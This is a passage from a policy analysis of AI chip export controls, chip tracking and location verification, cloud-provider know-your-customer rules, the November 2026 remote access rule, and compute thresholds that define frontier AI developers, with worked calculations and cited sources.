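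On 19 November 2026, BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule and restored the older licence requirements by country group. It also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. None of the five is under an arms embargo, but the Commerce Secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would be diverted elsewhere. The same rule restricts remote access to chips in foreign data centres, which affects compute providers.

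Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt from the new licences for the five countries if they meet certain conditions, though the exporter must report the sales. An American cloud company could therefore expand its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would have to wait for one. Chips may well be more likely to be diverted from a small local firm than from Microsoft, but because the exemption depends on nationality, it also puts honest local firms at a disadvantage to their American rivals.

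In four years, the same agency has issued a worldwide licensing system, abandoned it, relaxed the controls on China, and tightened those on five other countries. An advanced chip factory takes years to build, so companies have to plan for longer than any of these policies lasted.

### What Congress was weighing in December 2026

Congress was considering whether to take some of these decisions away from BIS. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, to which members attach other measures because Congress passes it every year. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the bill draws on three earlier bills, the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

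The AI Overwatch Act concerns chip sales. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Blackwell is the generation after the H200. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Congress would also have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

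The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China and give them 150 days to align their own controls. An earlier draft would have banned the Dutch company ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for American permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, so the US law would put a considerable part of its business at risk.

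The Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips after export. The House could vote on the whole defence bill within days of its release, but none of the three measures was law at that point.

### Estimating how many chips are smuggled

BIS admitted in 2025 that its controls had not entirely prevented chips from reaching China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The number of smuggled chips is much harder to establish because the shipments are not declared.

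Any estimate of how many chips are smuggled has to extrapolate from known cases, and nobody knows what share of smuggled chips is detected. Suppose journalists and prosecutors have found 20,000. If they find one chip in two, the total is 40,000, but if they find one in twenty, it is 400,000. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide that the median deserves little weight by itself.

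Johnson describes reports that Megaspeed, a Chinese company, made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia for AI chips, some of which may have gone to China. Assuming each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips. That is the most the company could have diverted over several years, and the real number could be far smaller. But if half of those chips reached China, they would exceed the median estimate for all smuggling in 2024.

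BIS has very few investigators. In 2025 it had one export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that includes four of the five countries that came under the licence requirement in November 2026. An officer who did nothing but inspect two sites a week could visit about a hundred in a year. Concentrated supply makes it easy to supervise Nvidia and TSMC, but smuggling happens among resellers and data centres, which are numerous and can close down and reopen under another name. The shortage of officials forces BIS to rely on suppliers to check their customers, and it also explains why lawmakers want evidence from the chips themselves.

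### Registries and location checks

The simplest way to track chips is a registry, which needs no new hardware. Sastry and colleagues propose an international one that would record who owns each AI chip. Manufacturers would report the first sale and owners would report any later transfer. Inspectors could use the registry to check whether a chip is where it should be. If it were missing, they would have reason to investigate, but the registry would not show where it had gone.

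A *location check* could help with that. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = speed of signal × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server receives a chip's reply within one millisecond of sending a request, the chip is within 100 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so another device can't answer for it.

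Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That accuracy would require a trusted server close enough to get a reply within a third of a millisecond. A 20-mile error hardly matters for telling whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it matters more if a smuggler moves chips between neighbouring data centres to satisfy an inspector. Voltgrid also reports that well-resourced adversaries could fake a chip's location. One way would be to extract the chip's secret key and install it in another device at the approved site.

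Nvidia already has such a tool, called Fleet Intelligence. It combines data from the server with communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The tool sends the chip's identity and location to the company that operates the chip, and BIS can see the records in an audit. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive any data outside audits.

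In November 2026 Nvidia announced that all foreign "neoclouds", companies whose business is renting out AI chips, would have to use the location-checking tool. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). That is a small number compared with Microsoft's holdings alone, which are equivalent to nearly 3.5 million H100s. Nvidia gave no starting date and did not say what would happen to an operator that refused. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, so older chips, including the H200s that BIS has considered for sale to China, would need some other proof of location.

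### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's definition of the term, which covers periodic audits of the place where the chips are supposed to be as well as devices in the chips. The department could therefore choose location signals, inspections or something else.

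Rehman objects that periodic inspections may be predictable. An owner who knows when the inspector will come can borrow chips to fill empty racks, or remove anything incriminating. Inspections at short notice would be much harder to cheat, though more intrusive for honest owners. The objection seems sound, and the department could address it when it writes the detailed rules.

Chip companies disputed whether the technology was ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and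 he has an interest in the bill's success. Nvidia's announcement later that month makes his account more believable, since a company would be unlikely to require its customers to use a tool that didn't work.

By December the bill's language was part of the defence bill, which was awaiting a vote. If the defence bill passes, it will make what Nvidia now asks of some customers a legal requirement for every exporter of covered chips.

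### Usage reports and limits on use

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is doing. A *usage meter* would count the operations a chip performs, so that an owner could show, for example, that no training run on its chips had passed a legal limit. The owner would send only the total, not the data or the model, to a regulator or a foreign inspector.

Ansari surveyed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rated how ready each one was. He classes on-chip metering as still needing research because nobody has built a working prototype. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, and a regulator could use them with little extra work. But they are meant to help engineers find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's internal software can tamper with them. They would be adequate for monitoring a cooperative cloud company but useless against someone determined to cheat.

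Other designs would go beyond counting and stop the chip. In one proposal by Petrie, which Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks would be spread across the chip, and each would hold a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation. When the allowance ran out, the owner would need a new licence to continue. The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need at most

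10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

which is 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. A rival design would put all the security in a single guarded processor that inspects everything going in and out of the chip. Engineers could protect one processor more easily than thousands of exposed blocks, but if an attacker defeated it there would be nothing else to stop him. Nobody has yet published figures for how much it would slow the chip down.

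Sastry and colleagues also discuss limiting the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed. This would hamper large training runs but still let people run finished models, and it wouldn't disclose any information. However, BIS still found the slower chips that Nvidia made for China too useful for training, which suggests that a physical limit would have to be much stricter to work.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and four more years to get it into enough chips to matter. If work had begun when his paper appeared in April 2026, the system would be ready between late 2031 and 2034. He warns that chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then, and a mechanism that only American designers install would not cover the chips a foreign government most wants to hide. So location checks are the only one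 of these controls that a government could realistically impose on chips sold in the next year or two.

### Few manufacturers, many owners

A tracking rule binds only a few chip designers, but everyone who owns their chips abroad must install software, keep records and let auditors in. Suppose, for illustration, that three designers each spend $10 million a year on a tracking system, and 3,000 foreign owners each spend $50,000 a year running it. The designers would pay $30 million a year and the owners $150 million. Counting only the three regulated companies would leave out the owners, who bear five-sixths of the cost.

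The owners also lose some control over what they bought. Nvidia imposed its November requirement as a condition of business, so a neocloud in Singapore that objects can't appeal to a court as it could against an official order. It can complain to Nvidia or buy different chips. Gatekeeper rules are hard to hold to account because they give private companies this kind of authority over third parties. The Chip Security Act would at least give that authority a basis in public law.

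People who use AI through these data centres would notice very little if the chips had to report their location. A patient using a chatbot, for example, would not have to identify herself. A location rule is therefore far less intrusive for users than one that screens them, even though it reaches well beyond the manufacturers. Usage limits could affect users more. If a hospital's chips stopped working because somebody had failed to renew a licence, patients would be among those harmed.

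### Objections and replies

#### The rules are too blunt

A performance threshold applies to a chip regardless of its use, and the foundry presumption affects even more harmless products, because phones, cars and game consoles also use advanced chips. The designers of those chips now have to show that a chip falls outside the controls before anyone will manufacture it.

BIS replies that it created the three ways past the presumption to exclude a substantial number of low-risk sales. A phone chip with 20 billion transistors, for example, needs only the foundry's attestation. This reply is fairly convincing for large designers with ordinary products. A start-up with an unusual chip has a harder time, because it must get onto a government list or find a packaging company that is already on one. Sastry and colleagues recommend regularly reviewing which technologies to control, but regular review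 has drawbacks too, as the policy changes since 2022 have shown.

#### China will make its own chips

If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they have a strong reason to buy from Huawei. Huawei can use the revenue to improve its chips, and American regulators lose influence over a growing part of the world's compute. Nvidia has told its investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there in its last quarter from less advanced chips. Huawei is already not far behind Nvidia in the Chinese market. The Chinese government has also denounced the three American bills. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the bills as a new escalation in the rivalry between the two countries.

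Supporters of the controls answer that China was determined to build its own chip industry anyway, and that its factories can't yet make enough good chips. Who is right depends on whether Huawei's output is limited by manufacturing capacity or by demand. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Chinese buyers want 2 million advanced chips a year and Huawei can make only 800,000. China then goes without every chip that Nvidia doesn't sell it, at least for now. If Huawei could make 2 million but lacked customers, the controls would supply them.

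Huawei's market share doesn't settle the question, because it can rise either when Huawei makes more chips or when Nvidia sells fewer and the market shrinks. Evidence about Huawei's factories would be more useful. The foreign direct product rule stops TSMC from making Huawei's chips, and the limits on equipment hinder its Chinese manufacturers, so supporters of the controls probably have the better argument in the short run. Their argument is much weaker over ten years, because a protected market of that size gives Chinese firms a strong reason to solve their manufacturing problems. If they succeed, the United States will have lost the chokepoint as well as the sales. The MATCH Act is meant to delay this by restricting chipmaking equipment, and it depends on Dutch and Japanese cooperation.

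#### The chips will spy on their owners

This objection is more serious for some mechanisms than for others. Authorities who know where a data-centre chip is learn about a company's property but very little about any person. A usage record is more sensitive, because a competitor who obtained it could work out when a developer was training a new model and how large the model was. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of this kind among the risks of governing compute, along with threats to personal privacy and a dangerous concentration of power.

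One proposal is to exclude small-scale computing, so that nobody tracks the graphics card in a home computer, and to develop technology that would let owners prove they had stayed within a limit without revealing anything else. A government could easily exclude home computers now, but the proof technology is mostly still a research project.

The harder problem with limits on use is that they concentrate power. A government that could refuse to renew a chip's licence could shut down an ally's hospitals and banks during a trade dispute. It might promise never to, but a buyer in Brazil or Indonesia would have to decide whether to believe it, and chips from Huawei would not carry that particular risk.

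## Controls on cloud compute providers

Compute providers keep their chips and rent out time on them, so they know who is using the chips and can stop them, whereas a chip maker gives up control of a chip when it sells it. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments should make providers intermediaries between regulators and the companies that develop or deploy the most capable models. Airlines play a similar role when they check passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board. Compute providers already have a similar legal duty to detect and report sexual images of children.

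Heim and colleagues describe four roles:

- *Securing systems*: the provider protects its customers' models and data from thieves, with locks and guards as well as firewalls.
- *Keeping records*: the provider stores information about who used how much computing power, and when. After an accident, investigators could use it to find out who trained the model.
- *Verifying claims*: the provider checks who the customer is, and whether the work on its chips matches what the customer has declared.
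- *Enforcing rules*: the provider slows, limits or cuts off a customer's access.

Providers' security is probably good enough to stop opportunistic thieves, but Heim and colleagues doubt it would stop well-resourced experts. Some claims are harder to verify than others.

The proposal covers companies that rent out computing power for customers to use as they like, but not services that sell access to a finished model. The health company in the earlier example would therefore face no checks for paying a developer to run its chatbot.

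### What a provider can see

A provider's bill records who the customer is, which chips it rented, how many, and for how long. From that alone, the provider can calculate the most computing the customer could have done:

most possible FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second of each chip

Suppose a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 30 days. Each chip can perform at most 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the limit is

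2,000 × 2,592,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training usually achieves about 40% of peak performance, so the true figure is probably closer to 2 × 10²⁴. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for training a model. A customer using H100s would need at least 28 million chip-hours to reach it, or about 70 million at 40% of peak. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve both figures. Very few customers buy that much, so a provider can rule out nearly everyone without looking at their work.

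A customer's bill doesn't show whether they used the chips to train one large model, train many small ones, or answer questions from the public. To find out, the provider would need basic technical data on how its hardware is running. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks while they constantly exchange data, whereas a public chatbot is busier in the day than at night. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use such data to tell large-scale training from large-scale use without reading the customer's files. They are less sure that this would work on customers who disguise their activity, for example by running pointless calculations to change the pattern.

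Providers can't learn other facts about a customer's work without examining its code or data. The 2023 order had a separate reporting requirement for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A provider could not have enforced it from its own records, because training uses chip-hours in the same way whether the data is DNA or text. A provider also can't tell whether a developer ran a particular safety test. If a customer runs several models and one is dangerous, the provider can close the whole account, but it can't block only that model without seeing which one is running.

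*Confidential computing* might eventually solve this problem. The hardware would hide the customer's work from the provider but produce a signed statement about it, for example that a particular test had been run on a particular model. Heim and colleagues say the technique needs more research before it could prove such detailed claims.

### Checking customers, step by step

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking, where they are meant to stop money laundering. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to follow similar rules, but only for customers whose compute use exceeds a threshold that would change with the technology.

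Suppose an unknown company asks to rent 40,000 H100s for 90 days, which is enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at ordinary efficiency. Under a scheme that combined Egan and Heim's proposal with the later work by Heim and colleagues, the provider would deal with the order as follows:

1. It compares the order with the threshold. Smaller orders go ahead without further checks.
2. It identifies the customer by asking for a registered name, an address, the source of payment and the owners behind any shell company.
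3. It verifies the answers against company registers, and looks for the customer and its owners on sanctions lists and BIS's list of restricted firms.
4. It asks what the chips are for. If developers must notify the government before a large training run, the provider asks for proof that this customer has done so.
5. During the rental, it compares the customer's use with the declaration. If the company said it would train several small models but all 40,000 chips are working together, it has to explain why.
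6. It reports the training run to the government if the law requires that, along with any discrepancy the customer can't explain.
7. It refuses or suspends service if the customer has broken the rules or an official orders it to. It could also reduce the number of chips while somebody investigates.

The easiest way for a company to evade the scheme is to split its order. It could rent 10,000 chips from each of four providers, and none of them would see an order above the threshold. Training across four sites is slower and harder, but a developer could do some stages of the work separately. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report in a standard form, so that a regulator can add the figures together. This would make the scheme more intrusive than its threshold suggests, because to catch a company that splits 40,000 chips four ways, the regulator would need reports on everyone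 who rents 10,000, and most of those customers would not be doing anything the rule targets.

### What became of the US proposals

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The order targeted hackers who rented American servers for their attacks, and it had little to do with AI. President Biden's 2023 order added a duty to report foreign customers who trained very capable models. In January 2024, the department published a draft rule covering both requirements.

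The draft set no minimum account size for identity checks. A foreign student who rented one small server would have had to prove her identity, and so would many Americans, since a company can't tell which customers are foreign without checking. Heim and colleagues warned at the time that some of the proposed measures might be too broad and could violate confidentiality. They also thought the reporting requirement for large training runs was too narrow, because it left out American customers, who could build a dangerous model just as easily.

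The department had not finalized the draft when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That removed the basis for reports on AI training. The 2021 order remained in force, but four years after it was issued, American cloud companies still had no general duty to identify their foreign customers.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

Export controls had left a large gap because BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud (Wiley, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). A Chinese company that couldn't import H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China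 from indirect access*). The House passed his bill to extend export controls to remote access, but the administration acted before the bill became law.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule controls chips according to where they will be used, and still doesn't treat renting them out as an export. Anyone who knows that an advanced chip will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain customers needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer it anywhere in the world. Those customers are companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and companies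 whose ultimate parent is based there. A Chinese group therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

Two law firms summarise the threshold differently. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power provided to "companies", while Wiley refers to "an entity". A data centre with ten unrelated Chinese customers, each using 80 H100s, would need a licence on the first reading, because together the customers use 12.7 million TPP, but not on the second.

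#### Linked data centres

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting its chips between two linked sites. If each site rented 400 H100s to Chinese customers, the two together would be over the limit, although each is well below it.

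A developer could stay outside the definition by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, for 7,000 in total. Those chips would be poorly suited to one big training run because they couldn't exchange data quickly enough, but they could run finished models well. They could also produce training data, since a model can write millions of practice answers at separate sites. BIS will probably have to clarify whether the rule would treat the sites as linked if the customer connected them itself.

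#### What counts as knowledge

The exporter must have "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable, and officials can infer this awareness when an exporter ignores the evidence or deliberately avoids finding out. This partly solves the problem in the Prodigy case, where a company had a reason to know less about its users, because an operator that never asks who owns its customers may still be found to have known.

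Tang reports that foreign data centres serving companies in the embargoed countries must also identify their end users. This requirement is close to the identity check Commerce drafted in 2024, but it applies to far fewer customers.

A data centre may need a licence even if it acquired its chips lawfully and never moves them. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule covers changes in use. If an operator in Brazil bought chips to serve local banks and later rented enough of them to a Chinese developer, that change could require a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export. The usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American parts doesn't apply, so having servers built in Taiwan would not exempt the operator.

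#### Ninety days for existing services

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to the restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". An operator could therefore lose its next shipment of chips, which it may care about more than a fine. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, so BIS would have only four weeks to consider the comments before the licence deadline.

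Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that recommendation systems, which choose the next product or video to show on online shops and social media, are exempt. The exemption spares a large commercial use of AI chips, but it depends on what the customer is running, which billing records don't show. A provider would have to either believe the customer or look more closely at its work. Telling a recommendation system from a language model requires a finer distinction than telling training from use, and a customer could hide a language model by calling it a recommendation system.

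### How many chips the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16 = 15,840, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 757.6.

The 758th H100 therefore takes a data centre over the limit. The table gives the same calculation for three generations of Nvidia chips.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second (16-bit) | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 990 | 15,840 | 758 |
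| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |

BIS doesn't count *sparsity*, a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the speed Nvidia can advertise, so these figures leave it out. Using the advertised speed instead would halve the number of chips.

This is a small amount of computing power for a cloud company, about 0.02% of what Microsoft owns. It is also small for a frontier developer. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take about seven and a half months to train on 758 H100s, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about ten years.

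It is a lot of computing power for running a model, though. At half a second of one chip's time per answer, 758 chips could produce about 130 million answers a day. A Chinese company could run a popular chatbot below the threshold, even if it had to train the model elsewhere. The threshold seems sensible if the aim is to slow the training of the best Chinese models, but it is far too high if the aim is to keep Chinese companies from using American chips at all.

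### Expected effects on Chinese developers

The effect on a Chinese developer such as Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, depends on how much of its computing power it rents abroad. Suppose a developer trains a model in three months on 3,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre. If the data centre had no licence and could rent the developer only 757 H100s, the same training run would take about a year.

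The actual delay could be much shorter, because the data centre could apply for a licence or the developer could use chips inside China, including any H200s that Chinese companies can import now that BIS considers such sales case by case. If neither made up for the loss, the developer would have to train smaller models or wait longer for each one.

Large Chinese companies with recommendation systems may suffer less, because they can keep renting chips for those systems and move their own domestic chips to language models. A start-up without a shopping site or a video app can't do that.

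### Industry's objections

The first complaints concern uncertainty. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. It also calls some of the rule's claims about data centres that served Chinese companies before the rule "significant but contestable". If BIS treated that business as already unlawful, an operator that had relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 could fairly say it had been told the opposite. The firm also suggests that operators consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese customers separate. That would make the total easier to count but leave some chips idle when demand from those customers fell.

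The rule's authorship also raises doubts. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen with a BIS rule. BIS must still interpret and enforce the rule, and with so few investigators it will depend heavily on what data centres choose to tell it.

### Precision and speed

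A government can control access to computing power more precisely through cloud providers than through chip sales. It can let a Chinese hospital rent 50 chips while preventing a developer from renting 5,000, and it can change those limits a month later. To restrict the use of a chip that has already been sold and shipped, the government first has to find it.

The Megaspeed case shows how long that can take. The company rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Tang reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed with Singapore's police the following month, when Nvidia also stopped selling to it. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. A provider could have cut off a suspicious customer in minutes, but in this case the suspect was itself a provider.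 The ability to act quickly is useful only when the provider is honest, and a dishonest one can also falsify the records that would reveal the problem.

Cutting off the wrong customer is expensive. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent, a developer with 40,000 of them pays $2.4 million a day, and a mistaken week-long suspension would waste nearly $17 million. If the chips are running a model that hospitals use, patients would also be affected. Reducing a customer's access during an investigation, as Heim and colleagues suggest, is usually better than an immediate ban.

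### Trade secrets and private policing

A cloud bill can be a trade secret because it reveals when a developer started a large training run and roughly how large it was. Google and Amazon, which rent chips to Anthropic and also compete with it, already have this information because they send the bills, so requiring them to keep records adds little risk by itself. Passing the records to a regulator adds another place from which they could leak, and requiring providers to examine customers' code or data would add far more risk.

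Heim and colleagues reply that the customers involved are a few large companies, and that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals more strictly than companies. That answers the privacy objection fairly well, but it does not address trade secrets, which belong to companies. A better protection is to forbid providers from looking inside customers' work without a specific suspicion, and to let an independent inspector look when such a suspicion exists.

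Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could also go beyond what the law requires by using their terms of service to promote safety. This would be quick, but a developer turned away by Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have few other places to rent 40,000 chips, and it could not challenge the decision in court except perhaps as a contract dispute. If a government wants providers to police their customers, it should at least ensure that those customers get written reasons for any refusal and can appeal to a public body.

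The remote access rule creates a similar problem, even though it comes from a government. Renting out 758 H100s at $2.50 an hour each brings in about $17 million a year. An operator that needs billions of dollars' worth of new chips may decide that no Chinese customer is worth the risk, including those renting 20 chips for medical research. The threshold allows operators to serve these customers but does not require them to.

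### Customers who move and developers who own their chips

A rule that applied only to American cloud companies would give customers a reason to switch to foreign providers. Heim and colleagues say their scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it. They also expect it could make American providers less attractive to foreign governments, which may not want a company that reports to Washington to run their computers.

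The remote access rule largely avoids this weakness because it applies to American chips regardless of who owns the data centre, so a customer who leaves Amazon for a Malaysian provider with the same chips does not escape it. According to Stan, BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. Malaysia's trade ministry has said that it will not let others use the country to get around export controls. The remaining way to avoid the rule is to rent Huawei's chips. As with the export controls themselves, how many customers do so depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

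Neither approach does much about developers who own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, because no outside provider can verify what they do. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal use like a customer's, so that it couldn't avoid the rules by saying it had no customers. This closes the legal loophole, but the company would still be checking itself. An independent provider might notice that a training run was ten times larger than its customer had declared, but a company that misreported its own run could keep records that matched its false report. A government therefore has to place the duties on these developers directly and send its own inspectors, so it has to decide which developers are important enough to inspect.

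## Deciding which developers count as frontier developers

A law that places duties on frontier developers has to define them, and the definition determines how many developers the law covers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American frontier firms at five to ten. A rule covering everyone who trains a model with more than 10²³ FLOP would reach many more developers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably passed that level by May 2025.

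### Four kinds of threshold

Most definitions of a frontier developer set a threshold for some quantity, such as revenue or training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts these thresholds into four kinds by what they measure. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI bill.

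| Threshold | Example | When the developer knows the figure | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Revenue above $500 million | Before training | Company accounts |
| Cost | More than 10²⁶ FLOP of training | Roughly, before training | Data centre records |
| Model | High score on a hacking test | After training | Repeat the test |
| Impact | 10,000 business users | After release | Sales records, though open-weight models may have none |

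Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to start from the purpose of the rule. If lawmakers want to spare start-ups, they can exempt companies with few staff or little revenue. If they are worried about a particular dangerous ability, they can test models for it. A threshold also has to use something that can be measured when the rule applies. A government can't use the number of customers to decide who must guard a model during training, because the model has no customers yet.

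The report cautions against using customary measures of company size. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may have few employees relative to their influence, and the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small developer can build a very influential model. A size threshold could miss such companies and catch a big manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI. Bommasani and colleagues consider thresholds based on test results and impact more promising for managing risk, but there is no agreement yet on which tests to trust.

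### The figures in the EU, California and New York

Lawmakers have mostly chosen a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk", according to European Commission guidelines (2025). Its developer must notify the Commission and take extra safety measures. A much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, helps identify which models are general-purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* equates it with training a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset.

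The law firm Freshfields explains that a developer whose model crosses the EU threshold can contest the classification, and that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. When designating a model this way, the Commission can consider other evidence, such as test results or whether the model has 10,000 registered business users.

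California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has two tiers of developers and places most of its duties on the upper tier. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning (further training to adapt a finished model). A *large* frontier developer must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including the revenue of any companies under common control.

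New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026). The act's definitions in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* use the same two figures, and the act exempts academic research at the state's universities. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes how legislators agreed to replace an earlier version's test, based on the cost of compute, with the revenue test.

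Training runs at the European and American compute thresholds differ greatly in cost. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and costs $2.50 an hour, a run at the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $17 million, and one at the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $174 million. These figures cover only the final run, not salaries or failed experiments.

As chips improve, a fixed dollar threshold corresponds to more compute. The final version of SB 1047 would have applied only to models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. At today's assumed price, every model above the compute threshold would also exceed the cost threshold. If the price fell to $1 per chip-hour, $100 million would buy 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer could pass the compute threshold without being covered.

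### Forecasts of how many models will pass

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, because developers keep using more compute. If the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run will be a tenth of the size of the largest run after about eighteen months.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how fast the numbers will rise. Their method has four steps:

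1. They project the total compute for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. That figure is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, and they call the weighting subjective.
2. They assign 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.
3. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.
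4. They draw models at random from each size band until the band's compute runs out, and repeat the whole simulation 1,000 times.

The table gives their median results. The two middle columns are running totals, while the last counts only each year's new models.

| Year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
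| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The 90% intervals for 2028 are wide, at 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. The numbers in the last column hardly change because its threshold rises with the largest run. A regulator with a fixed staff might well prefer a moving threshold for that reason, but by 2028 the threshold may have risen above a model that was dangerous in 2026 and is still just as dangerous.

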